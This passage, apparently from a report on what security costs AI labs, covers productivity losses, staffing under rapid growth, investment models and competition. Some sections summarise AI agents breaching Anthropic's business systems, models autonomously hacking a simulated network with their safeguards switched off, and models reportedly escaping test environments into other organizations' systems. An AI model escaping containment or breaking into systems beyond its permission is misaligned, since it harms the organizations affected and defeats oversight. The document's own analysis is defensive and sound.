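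Surveys of developers provide only a rough check on these calculations. Developers surveyed by Kumar and colleagues wanted to spend less time on security and compliance, but those who spent more than they wanted did not report significantly lower productivity. Only 8% of the 6,000 people invited gave complete answers, and the survey ran during a security push at Microsoft, when security work probably took more time than usual. Houck and colleagues classify 52% of working days at Microsoft as "bad" for the developer. Security and compliance duties are one of five kinds of problem that can make a day bad, but they don't report how many bad days security caused. Developers with three or more bad days a week produced 20% less code than their peers and were three times as likely to quit, so a control that makes many tolerable days bad could do more harm than the time it takes would suggest.

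### The limit of people's patience

Employees experience the controls together, although the formula treats each one separately. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. Their decisions depended on how much of a burden compliance was to them personally and what they thought they gained from it. Effort that didn't help with their main work added up over time, and past a certain point they stopped complying. The paper calls this limited supply of effort the compliance budget.

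*Comply or die is dead*, which draws on a later and larger set of interviews, supports this finding. It analyses the reasons 126 employees gave for breaking security rules and identifies a perceived conflict with productive work. Neither study measures how much employees will tolerate, and both rely on employees' own accounts. AI researchers might tolerate more because they understand the harm a stolen model could do, or less because a rival would gladly hire them.

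If researchers will put up with only so much security, a lab should choose its controls carefully. A screen that locks every 15 minutes annoys all 1,000 researchers, while two-party control affects perhaps 50 and protects the weights directly. Removing needless logins before introducing stricter controls would then save a few minutes and also leave people more willing to read an approval request properly, or to ask for an exception instead of finding a way round the rule.

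### Closed projects and closed buildings

The formula doesn't fit limits on who may see which project, because the people affected often aren't waiting for anything. A researcher who doesn't know that another team has already tried an idea tries it again. According to Brundage, dividing up information about a lab's models and methods also means that fewer people look at each research problem, which may slow progress.

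Repeated experiments could cost more than the researcher time lost to the controls. Suppose a lab spends $2.5 billion a year on computing for research and training, a third of the $7.5 billion estimated earlier for a lab of this size. If secrecy between teams leads them to repeat 1% of that work, the lab wastes $25 million, slightly more than the value of all the time lost in the better case. People get around the secrecy by talking to friends on other teams, which may prevent a repeated experiment but leaves no record of who knows what.

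A lab that wants to stop criminals from copying the weights can mostly avoid losing research time to secrecy between projects. It can restrict access to the file and still let researchers discuss their work freely. Secrecy between projects mainly protects research ideas, which is a separate goal.

The strictest physical limits at AI companies have a different purpose too. The Financial Times presents OpenAI's as a defence against state espionage and Meta's as part of the same effort by large technology companies. Constantin, relaying the newspaper's November 2026 report, describes "tented spaces" and turnstiles inside OpenAI's offices, with private and public meeting rooms in separate areas under different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need advance approval to visit. Passing through a turnstile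 takes seconds, but a closed building prevents the chance conversations in which one team hears about another's results. Neither company has published an estimate of that loss, and it doesn't belong in the cost of the baseline.

### How much the higher levels would slow research

Warnings that security would cripple AI research mostly concern protection against states. In *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres and weights, Lisa Thiergart (2025) says the extreme separation of information typical of secret US government programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs". She has little reason to exaggerate the obstacles, because she co-leads a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want US labs to have the option of reaching SL5 within three years. She also considers US security clearances too slow for the industry and thinks it would be extremely hard to get top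 engineers to move to remote data centres.

Brundage gives the only number, a hypothetical one. He writes that a company whose rivals were only a few months behind couldn't accept a measure that slowed its research or product development by 50%. For 1,000 researchers, a 50% slowdown would mean losing the work of 500 people, worth $400 million a year, compared with 29 people in the better case and 87 in the worse one. He adds that most measures slow work far less, but that introducing them all at once would be very disruptive, so companies add them gradually.

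Brundage also argues that security costs more in slower research than in direct spending. That would be true of a measure that halved the speed of research, since the $400 million loss would be more than three times the middle security budget. It is probably false for the criminal-resistant baseline, where salaries cost four times as much as the lost time in the better case and somewhat more in the worse case.

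These views on the higher levels are informed guesses. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, so few AI researchers had worked under anything stricter. Evidence from defence laboratories would be only partly useful, because AI labs employ many foreign citizens and change their software far more often.

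## What rapid growth adds to the bill

The $117 million budget is for a lab that stays at 2,000 people. A lab that doubles its staff every year has to keep hiring security people to maintain the same protection, and it tends to fall behind because hiring takes time.

### Hiring to stand still

Suppose a lab grows from 2,000 to 4,000 people in a year and wants to keep 5% of them in security, about the share Anthropic reported:

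*new posts = 5% × 4,000 − 5% × 2,000 = 200 − 100 = 100*

The lab also has to replace people who leave. With steady growth, the security team averages about 144 people over the year. If a tenth of them leave, the lab needs 14 replacements on top of the 100 new posts, or 114 security hires in all. If a fifth leave, it needs 129 hires. At the $800,000 per person assumed earlier, the new posts add $80 million a year once filled.

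Those hires arrive late. A manager has to get each post approved, find a candidate and wait for that person to leave another job. If this takes six months, the team is always the right size for the company of half a year ago. A company that doubles in a year grows by a factor of 1.414 (the square root of two) in six months, so at the end of the year:

*headcount six months earlier = 4,000 ÷ 1.414 = 2,828*

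*security staff = 5% × 2,828 = 141*

*actual share = 141 ÷ 4,000 = 3.5%*

The lab is 59 people short. The same sum works for any rate of growth:

*actual share = intended share ÷ (yearly growth factor)^(delay in years)*

| Staff growth in a year | 3-month delay | 6-month delay | 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.9% | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 4.1% | 3.3% |
| 100% | 4.2% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
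| 200% | 3.8% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Slow hiring hardly matters at a company that grows by 10% a year, but it leaves a lab that doubles every year short of staff for as long as the doubling continues. The shortage can even look like careful spending, because leaving 59 posts unfilled saves the lab money at a rate of $47 million a year.

AI companies have grown this fast. The Information, a technology news site, reported these staff numbers for 2023. The last column applies the formula to them, treating each increase as a full year's growth:

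| Company | Early 2023 | Late 2023 | Growth factor | Security share with a 6-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 85 | 300 | 3.5 | 2.7% |
| Synthesia | 139 | 300 | 2.2 | 3.4% |
| OpenAI | 375 | 770 | 2.1 | 3.5% |
| Cohere | 150 | 275 | 1.8 | 3.7% |

A company of 300 growing at Anthropic's pace would have had only eight of the 15 security staff it wanted. Labs with thousands of employees probably can't triple in size in a year, but they have far more positions to fill.

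A lab can avoid the gap by hiring for the headcount it expects in six months. To keep security at 5% of staff while doubling every year, it needs filled and open security posts equal to about 7.1% of current staff. If growth stalls, the lab is left with more security staff than it needs. Anthropic's 5.2% in May 2025 could be the result of such a plan. If its staff were doubling every year and its security hiring ran six months behind, it would have been aiming for about 7.4%, near the middle of its forecast range of 5-10%.

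Even a fully staffed security team is less effective when many of its members are new. In the example with 200 security staff at the end of the year, about 67 joined in the last six months. If new people get half as much done while they learn the systems, the team does the work of about 167 experienced people, or 4.2% of the lab's staff.

These sums may well exaggerate the problem. Some security jobs don't grow with headcount, so a lab of 4,000 may need a smaller share of its staff in security than a lab of 2,000. If 4% is enough at the larger size, the lab needs only 60 new posts, and a team of 141 is 19 people short instead of 59.

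### What grows along with the staff

As a company hires more people, attackers gain more ways in. A growing lab adds to all six of the main routes of attack that Anthropic considered for its ASL-3 standard: employees' devices, suppliers, offices, cloud systems, accounts that gain more access than they should, and the removal of data.

| What grows | What an attacker gains | Extra security work |
|---|---|---|
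| Laptops and phones | More devices to infect or steal | Patching, program approval |
| Accounts and permissions | More ways to get from a minor account to a sensitive system | Finding and removing unneeded access |
| Outside software | Flaws in other companies' products | Reviews, limits on what each product can read |
| Offices | More doors, visitors and meeting rooms | Guards, badges, guest checks |
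| Computing sites | More servers that someone may have set up wrongly | Configuration checks, audits of partners |
| AI agents | Login credentials that nobody may be watching | Limits, logs, a named owner for each agent |

Permissions can grow faster than staff, because a larger lab also has more systems. If 2,000 people can each reach 50 systems, the security team has 100,000 permissions to track. If the staff doubles and each person can reach 70 systems, the total rises to 280,000.

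AI agents can make the number of accounts grow much faster than the staff. Suppose each of the 2,000 employees starts the year with two agents that have their own credentials, and each of the 4,000 ends it with ten. The number of accounts rises from 6,000 to 44,000, more than sevenfold, while the staff doubles. Software can create and delete most of these accounts, so the lab doesn't need seven times as many people to manage them. But it does need rules for what each kind of agent may access, and someone has to investigate when an agent does something odd.

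This last job guards against something that has already happened. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that several leading labs admitted in 2026 that their models had escaped test environments and got into other organizations' systems. *Anthropic's AI Models Hacked Three Organizations During Testing* (IANS Research, 2026) advises companies to keep tamper-resistant logs of agents' actions for long enough to reconstruct them months later. If agents double the middle budget's 5 terabytes of logs a day, storing and searching the extra logs costs $2.7 million a year.

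New computing sites add work even when another company runs them. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have controls equivalent to its own, including code review by several people, protection against insiders and approval for access. A lab that starts renting from a fourth cloud company therefore has a fourth set of controls to check, and each provider's login and network systems work a little differently.

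### Why late controls cost more

A security control is easiest to add before people get used to working without it. When a lab writes a new data tool, its engineers can design it to send out only small summaries. Once 200 researchers use a tool that sends out whole files, someone has to find out which transfers they need, build a replacement and persuade them to switch, without stopping a training job. New employees also accept a locked-down laptop more easily than people who have worked for two years without those restrictions.

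For example, suppose a lab has 100 systems with no egress limit. Building a limit into a new system takes an engineer one week, and adding one to a running system takes three. Over the next year the lab scraps 40 old systems and builds 140 new ones, so it ends with 200. At $800,000 for an engineer who works 44 weeks a year, its choices cost:

| Plan | Engineer-weeks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait a year, then add limits to all 200 systems | 200 × 3 = 600 | $10.9 million |
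| Add limits to the 100 old systems now and build them into new ones | 100 × 3 + 140 × 1 = 440 | $8.0 million |
| Build limits into new systems now and add them to the 60 surviving old ones after a year | 140 × 1 + 60 × 3 = 320 | $5.8 million |

Starting with the new systems is cheapest because the lab spends nothing on tools it is about to scrap. But this leaves the old systems open for a year, which is hard to justify for any that can reach the weights. Waiting for better AI coding tools would be the cheapest plan only if adding a limit to a running system next year took less work than building one into a new system today.

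Each old system that stays open should have a recorded exception, with an owner and an end date. Exceptions are therefore a measurable backlog of unfinished security work. Suppose staff ask for 100 exceptions a month at the start of the year, the number doubles with headcount, and the team that closes them is six months behind in size. It closes 71 for every 100 that people open. Over the year:

*opened: 1,731*

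*closed: 1,224*

*added to the backlog: 507*

If growth continues at the same rate, the backlog grows by another 1,014 exceptions the following year. The cost of clearing it depends on what the exceptions are for. At four hours each, one person could clear the first year's 507 in a little over a year. If each requires a week of engineering, clearing those 507 takes 11.5 people one year and costs about $9 million.

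The age of the exceptions near the weights is a better measure than the number of open exceptions, which is easy to misread. One exception that lets a training cluster bypass its egress limit matters more than 300 for harmless programs on laptops. A team under pressure to lower the count can also replace ten narrow exceptions with one broad one, which makes security worse. In May 2025 Anthropic planned to improve how it tracked whether staff resolved exceptions on time and to shorten the time between a new risk appearing and being fixed, but it published no figures for either.

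### How Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems

The Washington Post made Cathedral's test of Anthropic public in October 2026. Cathedral was a startup only months old, and its researchers were working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme. According to *Former DOGE Staffers’ New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026), Cathedral's AI agents took less than 12 hours to find a way in through flaws in other companies' business software.

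They reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed that they got into a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held business contacts and some basic user account records. It said they did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights.

凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Post's story, gives the most detailed account of the two sides' arguments. Cathedral's draft report described a serious gap between what attackers can now do and the defences around America's most vulnerable technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications, broken the programme's rules and not disclosed everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral said it had followed good research practice and looked at as little data as possible.

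They also disagree about how easy it was. Anthropic said the researchers had first spent several days failing to break into its own software. Both accounts can be true if the 12 hours began when the agents turned to the outside products. Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It then disabled the affected software until the supplier confirmed a fix.

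Cathedral sells AI security tools and benefits from a dramatic result, while Anthropic has reason to play it down to reassure customers. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, had less at stake and reviewed the draft at the Post's request. Stamos thought the researchers had found a significant problem. Stamos also thought that connecting outside applications to company systems is a risk for everyone, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

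The intruders' route fits the argument about growth. Anthropic's own software held up for days, but the intruders got in through products for sales, personnel and administration, which a company adds as those departments expand. One intrusion isn't enough to establish how often this happens, or whether Anthropic's growth caused the lapse, since a slow-growing company could have bought the same software.

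The intrusion is also only weak evidence that the protection around the weights works. Researchers who access as little data as possible may stop well before a thief would. A criminal might not need to go further, since salaries and private messages are enough to extort a company.

More supplier reviews would help only partly. A growing lab takes on eight new suppliers a week, twice the earlier rate. At 15 hours each, checking them takes 120 hours a week, or about 3.5 full-time people once leave is counted. Even a careful reviewer can miss a flaw in a product whose code only the supplier can see. Limiting what each product can read and deleting unused connections would probably help more, because a flaw in the sales software would then expose sales records and little else.

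### AI makes attacks cheaper

Cathedral's agents did in hours what might once have taken a team of specialists much longer. The AI Security Institute, a UK government research body, put a price on such work in a test. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, without human help. The network has stronger controls than the institute's earlier test networks and no deliberately planted way in.

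Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools.

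The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute switched off the safeguards meant to stop the models from helping with cyberattacks, so the results don't show what the public can do with the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. The $168 covers only the use of the model. A real criminal would also need a model without safeguards, a foothold in the network and a way to avoid being noticed.

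Still, these amounts are small compared with the budgets RAND assumes for attackers in its security levels. The $10,000 it assigns to a single professional attacker would pay for 59 runs at the median cost, and the $1 million for a crime syndicate would pay for almost 6,000. Money would no longer limit how many companies such a group could attack, or how often. At a lab with no night staff, a 15.4-hour run that started at 6 p.m. would also go almost entirely unwatched, since it would end at about 9:24 the next morning.

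Criminals with ordinary access to AI get less dramatic results, but they already attack on a large scale. Yildirim cites a Reuters report on a hacker who used agents running on DeepSeek's models and Anthropic's Claude Code to attack more than 1,200 business websites and broke into more than 100 over several weeks. A year earlier, Anthropic had warned that less experienced groups with fewer resources could potentially carry out large-scale attacks (quoted in Smith, 2025).

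IANS Research concludes that AI agents mainly speed up the use of existing weaknesses, and it recommends fixing exposed services, logins and software supply chains before buying defences aimed at AI. For a growing lab, that means clearing the backlog of security exceptions first. Zero Energy is a partial counterexample, because its builders had followed good practice and left no weakness on purpose. The models still got in, so the network had flaws its builders and reviewers had missed. A lab that doubles every year and has exceptions outstanding probably has more such flaws.

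### AI also makes testing cheaper

Defenders can run the same kind of test on themselves, as OpenAI does in what it calls security sprints. The next sprint is the joint test with Cathedral, which OpenAI announced on 2 November 2026, a week after the news about Anthropic. Cathedral's chief executive, Gavin Kliger, described the work as finding weaknesses and testing fixes, with the aim of continuous defence.

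A leading lab has advantages here that most companies lack. It can use its newest models before anyone else, with the safeguards off, and give them its source code and network plans. An outside attacker has to discover much of this information. OpenAI has not published what its sprints cost or how many flaws they found, so their value is hard to judge.

The institute's prices give a rough idea of the cost. One test a day at the median price comes to:

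*365 × $168 = $61,320 a year*

That is less than 4% of the $1.67 million that the middle budget allows for outside attack tests. A real lab's network is larger than the simulated one, but daily tests would cost only about $600,000 even at ten times the price.

Fixing flaws costs more than testing for them. If the tests find two real flaws a week, and each takes 30 hours to understand, fix and check, the repairs take about 1.8 full-time people and cost $1.4 million a year, 23 times the price of the tests. A lab that pays for testing without adding people to make repairs will mostly get a longer list of known flaws. AI can write many of the fixes, but the team that owns a system still has to check that the change doesn't break anything.

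AI probably raises a growing lab's security costs at first, because attackers can use cheaper attacks immediately, while the lab needs time to fix the flaws that cheaper testing finds. Over a longer period AI could lower those costs, especially if it does more of the routine work that now requires new hires. In May 2025 Anthropic planned to automate more of the work of implementing and checking security controls.

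The hiring sums give a target for such savings. To make up for a six-month delay at a lab that doubles every year, 141 people have to do the work of 200, or 41% more each. If AI can help with only half of their work, they have to do that half about 2.4 times as fast. This seems achievable for sorting alerts and reviewing routine changes, but it is much less likely for persuading a research team to give up a tool it relies on.

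## How much a lab would rationally spend

A purely self-interested lab would keep spending on security until another dollar no longer reduced its expected losses by a dollar. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, turned this idea into a model that economists still use and extend.

### The Gordon and Loeb model

The model has four parts: the chance that someone attacks during the year, the chance that an attack succeeds if the lab spends nothing extra, the loss if it does, and the effect of spending on the chance of success. The first three multiply to give the expected loss:

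*expected loss = chance of an attack × chance that it succeeds × loss*

Let S(z) be the chance that an attack succeeds after the lab spends z dollars on extra security. The gain from spending is:

*net benefit = chance of an attack × [S(0) − S(z)] × loss − z*

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar spent on security lowers the chance of a breach by less than the one before, and that no amount of money brings that chance to zero. The lab should therefore spend until the last dollar lowers its expected loss by one dollar. If even the first dollar lowers the expected loss by less than a dollar, the lab should spend nothing extra.

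Further results require a formula for S(z), called the breach function. Gordon and Loeb studied two families of formulas, and in both, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss. In the simplest version of the first family, it is never more than 25%.

### A $2 billion model

Suppose there is a 40% chance that a capable criminal group attacks a lab this year, and that half of such attacks would succeed. The yearly chance of a theft is 20%. If a theft costs the lab $2 billion:

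*expected loss = 20% × $2 billion = $400 million*

*ceiling = $400 million ÷ 2.718 = $147 million*

The best amount to spend is usually well below the ceiling. It is highest when security is moderately effective, because very effective controls remove most of the risk for little money, while most of the money spent on ineffective ones is wasted. The next table uses the simplest version of the first family, in which the chance of a theft is 20% ÷ (1 + spending ÷ the sum that halves the chance).

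| Spending that halves the chance | Best yearly spending | Chance of theft that remains |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $53 million | 3.2% |
| $25 million | $75 million | 5% |
| $100 million | $100 million | 10% |
| $200 million | $83 million | 14% |
| $400 million | $0 | 20% |

A lab that treated $147 million as its spending target would overspend in every row of the table. Some risk remains even at the best level of spending, because removing it would cost more than it saves.

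Nobody outside the labs knows the chance or the loss, and the labs may not know them either. The ceiling moves in proportion to both:

| Yearly chance of theft | Loss of $200 million | $500 million | $2 billion | $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.7 million | $1.8 million | $7.4 million | $37 million |
| 5% | $3.7 million | $9.2 million | $37 million | $184 million |
| 20% | $15 million | $37 million | $147 million | $736 million |

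The model covers spending on top of existing security, so the right comparison is with the extra cost of the baseline. That cost is about $62 million a year before lost research time, and it is below the ceiling in only three of the twelve cases.

A 20% annual chance looks high on past evidence. If five labs had each faced it independently for three years, the chance that none lost its weights would have been only 3.5% (0.8 to the power of 15). At 5% a year, it would have been 46%. The leaks that RAND knew of in 2024 came from people who already had access, not from outside criminals. But a lab may not notice a theft or may not disclose it, and AI has since made attacks much cheaper.

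### Where the 37% rule fails

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling holds for every breach function that meets their assumptions. Willemson showed that it doesn't in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, by constructing functions that meet the assumptions but make it rational to spend up to half of the expected loss. If one technical condition is relaxed, the share can approach 100%. Kjell Hausken had already found functions for which the ceiling fails, but his departed further from the original assumptions.

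In the extreme case, a $390 million set of controls reduces a $400 million risk in proportion to how much of the set the lab has built, and removes the whole risk when complete. Each dollar saves slightly more than a dollar, so the lab should buy the whole set. Some security controls may be closer to this case than to a smooth curve. An egress limit, for example, does little if one fast connection remains open.

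The original model also treats the chance of an attack as fixed, although criminals choose their targets. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs and gains. With such an attacker, it may be worth the defender spending as much as the full potential loss, and the spending level given by the original model is often too low.

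Gordon and Loeb acknowledge other limits themselves. They assume that the company is risk-neutral, so it treats a 20% chance of losing $2 billion as equal to a certain loss of $400 million. That is reasonable for a lab with cash reserves as large as Anthropic's, but a small lab that the loss would bankrupt should pay more to avoid the risk. They also assume no fixed costs, which matters less here because adding $10 million a year for one-off engineering would only raise the ceiling from $147 million to $157 million.

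The model is still useful for deciding what to protect. In Gordon and Loeb's second family of functions, spending nothing on extremely exposed information can be best, because the money barely lowers the risk. Research ideas may be an example, since Brundage suspects that protecting most of them would cost too much. Model weights are easier to contain, so protecting them is a better use of the money.

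### What a stolen model costs its owner

A lab whose model is stolen still has its own copy, so it loses much less than the cost of training the model.

**Extortion** is the most direct. The thieves can demand money to keep the file private, but a lab that pays can't check that they deleted it. They would surely demand more for a leading model's weights than the $25,000 asked for Mistral's code.

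Lost customers could cost more. After a lab's weights are stolen, a bank may worry that its own data will be next. Most customers who stay will do so because the lab's service still works and a criminal's copy comes with no support or contract.

Rivals could run a stolen model and undercut the lab's prices because they didn't pay to train it. Established companies would risk lawsuits if they did this openly, so the main threat is from anonymous services and from companies in countries where the lab can't enforce its rights. A public leak would do more damage than a private sale, because anyone with enough hardware could run the model.

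**Legal liability** is the hardest cost to estimate. A theft of weights alone would probably lead to fewer claims than a theft of personal data. Victims of a crime committed with the stolen model might sue, but they would have to show that the lab was at fault and that the harm would not have happened without the model.

The table below gives rough guesses for a 2,000-person lab with $13.2 billion in yearly revenue, the same revenue figure used earlier. It assumes that half of any lost revenue would have been profit.

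| Cost of one theft, $ million | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransom, or the cost of refusing it | 1 | 20 | 100 |
| Investigation and rebuilding | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| Lost trust (0.1%, 1% or 5% of a year's revenue) | 7 | 66 | 330 |
| Sales lost to copies (0%, 1% or 10% of revenue at first, then shrinking 13-fold a year) | 0 | 26 | 257 |
| Legal claims and fines | 0 | 30 | 300 |
| **Total** | **18** | **172** | **1,087** |

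Even the high total is well below $2 billion. At a 20% yearly chance of theft, the most a lab would rationally spend is about $13 million using the middle total and $80 million using the high one. If the middle guess is right, the value of the weights to the lab would not justify the baseline's extra cost.

The lab may have more at stake, for two reasons. First, the same controls also protect its code, customer data and research, and Gordon and Loeb did not model a single investment that protects several things. Second, investors might react strongly to a theft. If a theft lowered the value of a $200 billion lab by 1%, its owners would lose $2 billion, although part of that loss would reflect costs already in the table.

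### How fast the loss shrinks

A stolen model loses value as other companies offer equal performance for less. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell 13-fold a year on average, but the rate slowed from 75-fold a year when a level of performance was new to 4.7-fold two years later.

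If sales lost to a stolen copy shrink at the same rate as this cost, the total is:

*total loss = yearly rate of loss at the start ÷ ln(factor by which it shrinks in a year)*

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For example, if the copy at first costs the lab $100 million a month, or $1.2 billion a year, a 13-fold yearly fall gives $1.2 billion ÷ ln 13 = $1.2 billion ÷ 2.565 = $468 million.

Other researchers find slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a five- to tenfold fall each year. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index that adjusts for the quality of the models on sale. The index roughly halved each year.

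| Yearly fall in the price of equal performance | Time for the loss to halve | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye) | 3.2 months | $0.47 billion |
| 5-fold (*The Price of Progress*, low end) | 5.2 months | $0.75 billion |
| 2.1-fold (Zhu) | 11.4 months | $1.64 billion |

With Zhu's rate, the high total for one theft rises from $1.1 billion to $1.7 billion. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models use more tokens per task. If customers care mostly about that price, a stolen model could keep its value longer than any row implies. But free alternatives limit how long a copy stays scarce. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models.

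When prices fall rapidly, a lab can relax controls on its older models, but it still has to pay for security because each new model gives thieves something new to steal. If the theft of a new model would cost the lab $2 billion and that loss falls 13-fold in a year, the theft of the same model a year later would cost $154 million. At a 20% chance of theft, the ceiling on rational security spending falls from $147 million to $11 million.

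### Harm to outsiders

A lab doesn't pay for most of the harm that a theft from it does to other people. Economists call such harm an externality. The Council of Economic Advisers warned in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that externalities can make it rational for companies to spend less on cybersecurity than would be best for society. The gap can be especially wide when a theft stays secret. Brundage points out that users and national security could then suffer while the company suffers no consequences.

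The harm could be very large. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In 2023 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat that the company worried much more about dangerous people getting the technology than about losing valuable property. Clinton spent almost half the working day thinking about how to protect the weights file.

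Even a small chance of disaster can make the expected harm to outsiders larger than the lab's own loss. If one theft in 1,000 led to an attack that caused $8 trillion of damage, the average theft would do $8 billion of harm to outsiders, four times the lab's own loss of $2 billion. The table keeps the 20% chance of theft and assumes that spending $100 million halves it.

| Harm to outsiders per theft | Ceiling | Best yearly spending | Chance of theft that remains |
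|---|---|---|---|
| None | $147 million | $100 million | 10% |
| $2 billion | $294 million | $183 million | 7.1% |
| $8 billion | $736 million | $347 million | 4.5% |
| $98 billion | $7.4 billion | $1.3 billion | 1.4% |

With $8 billion of outside harm, the best level of spending for society is about three and a half times the best level for the lab. The lower rows are only rough estimates, because Gordon and Loeb's model excludes catastrophic losses and the protection of public assets. People usually want to pay more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe, so the true gap is probably wider.

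The harm a stolen model can do to people outside the lab also shrinks more slowly than the lab's own loss. A cheaper model from another company draws customers away from the stolen copy, but a terrorist still has a use for the copy if the cheaper model refuses dangerous requests. The copy keeps adding to the danger until an equally capable model without safeguards is available elsewhere.

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct materially affects. Its board can therefore legally spend more on security than would maximize profit, but the duty doesn't specify how much more.

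### When a control costs speed

Competition can stop labs from adopting a control even when it would pay for itself. Suppose that a control saves each of two labs $60 million a year in expected losses and costs $40 million to run. It also delays products, so a lab that adopts it alone loses $50 million of profit to its rival. If both adopt it, neither gains customers from the other. The table gives each lab's yearly gain or loss, in millions of dollars:

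| | Lab B adopts | Lab B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A adopts** | A +20, B +20 | A −30, B +50 |
| **Lab A skips** | A +50, B −30 | A 0, B 0 |

Lab A earns more by skipping the control whatever lab B does, and the same is true for lab B. Both therefore skip it and earn nothing, although both would earn $20 million if they adopted it together. This trap exists when the control saves more than it costs to run, but less than that cost plus the profit a lab loses by adopting it alone. A rule that binds every lab would remove the trap.

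Anthropic applies similar reasoning to the pace of AI development. Mowshowitz reads its stock market filing as a refusal to slow down unilaterally. The company accepts outside evaluators even if other labs don't, but wants the other measures to apply across the industry.

Shared tools could also make controls cheaper and less disruptive. Brundage suggests that governments and philanthropists pay for open-source software that lets a lab's staff run and adjust a model without being able to take its weights.

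The usual reply is that the baseline slows a lab too little for the trap to matter. If a lab loses only $5 million of profit by adopting the control when its rival doesn't, lab A gains a net $15 million by adopting it alone and $20 million if lab B adopts it too. If lab A skips the control, it earns $0 when lab B also skips it and $5 million when lab B adopts it. Each lab therefore adopts the control whatever its rival does.

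The earlier estimates of friction mostly support this reply. Apart from logins, the controls take about 2% of researchers' time in the better case and 6% in the worse one. If research slows by the same proportion, a lab loses about eight or 23 days a year. A lab with a three-month lead could tolerate the smaller delay, but the larger one would use up a quarter of its lead.

Security also protects the lab's lead. If a theft would wipe out a three-month lead and the yearly chance of one is 20%, the lab can expect to lose about 18 days of lead a year. Controls that halve the chance save nine days, slightly more than the eight days of delay they cause in the better case. At a 5% chance, they save only about two. A theft by criminals probably wouldn't erase the whole lead, because established rivals couldn't openly use the stolen model. Protecting the lead is therefore a weaker reason to adopt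 the baseline than the fact that it slows the lab only slightly if the controls are run well.

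## Whether money or organizational will is the limit

A leading lab can easily afford the criminal-resistant baseline. Anthropic's $131 billion in reserve would cover the $117 million yearly budget for more than 1,100 years. Yet former employees and outside researchers keep reporting basic gaps at rich labs. People commonly give four explanations, each of which calls for a different remedy: the lab lacks money, it can't find staff, it can't give up speed, or its leaders don't make security a priority.

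### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Money | Poor labs are weaker than rich ones. Expensive controls are missing and cheap ones are in place. |
| Scarce staff | Posts stay open at high pay. Work goes slowly even after leaders have decided to do it. |
| Lost speed | Controls that cost time are missing, whatever their price. Labs accept them once rivals must do the same. |
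| Low priority | Even cheap and quick controls are missing. Leaders set warnings aside, then act fast after an incident without new money. |

Leaders who refuse a security control usually say that it would slow the company down, whether that is their real reason or security is just a low priority. The size of the delay helps to show which. If a control would slow research by a tenth, a lab that refuses it may be responding sensibly to competition, but if it would take one engineer a few weeks, the lab's leaders probably don't care much about security. Organizational will, in this sense, is leaders' readiness to give up money or time that the company can easily spare.

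Money does little to limit security at the leading labs, though it may well hold back a lab of 200 people. Leading labs have left inexpensive security measures undone for years. OpenAI raised its bug bounty rewards only in November 2026, as Pogorelec reports. A similar increase would cost the 2,000-person lab about $1 million a year. OpenAI must have had the money to raise its rewards earlier, but it may have thought the old ones attracted enough reports.

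### Microsoft's old key

The best-documented test of these explanations comes from outside AI. In 2023 hackers linked to China read the email of senior American officials by forging logins to Microsoft's cloud. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, investigated the breach for the US government. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that the hackers had got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did.

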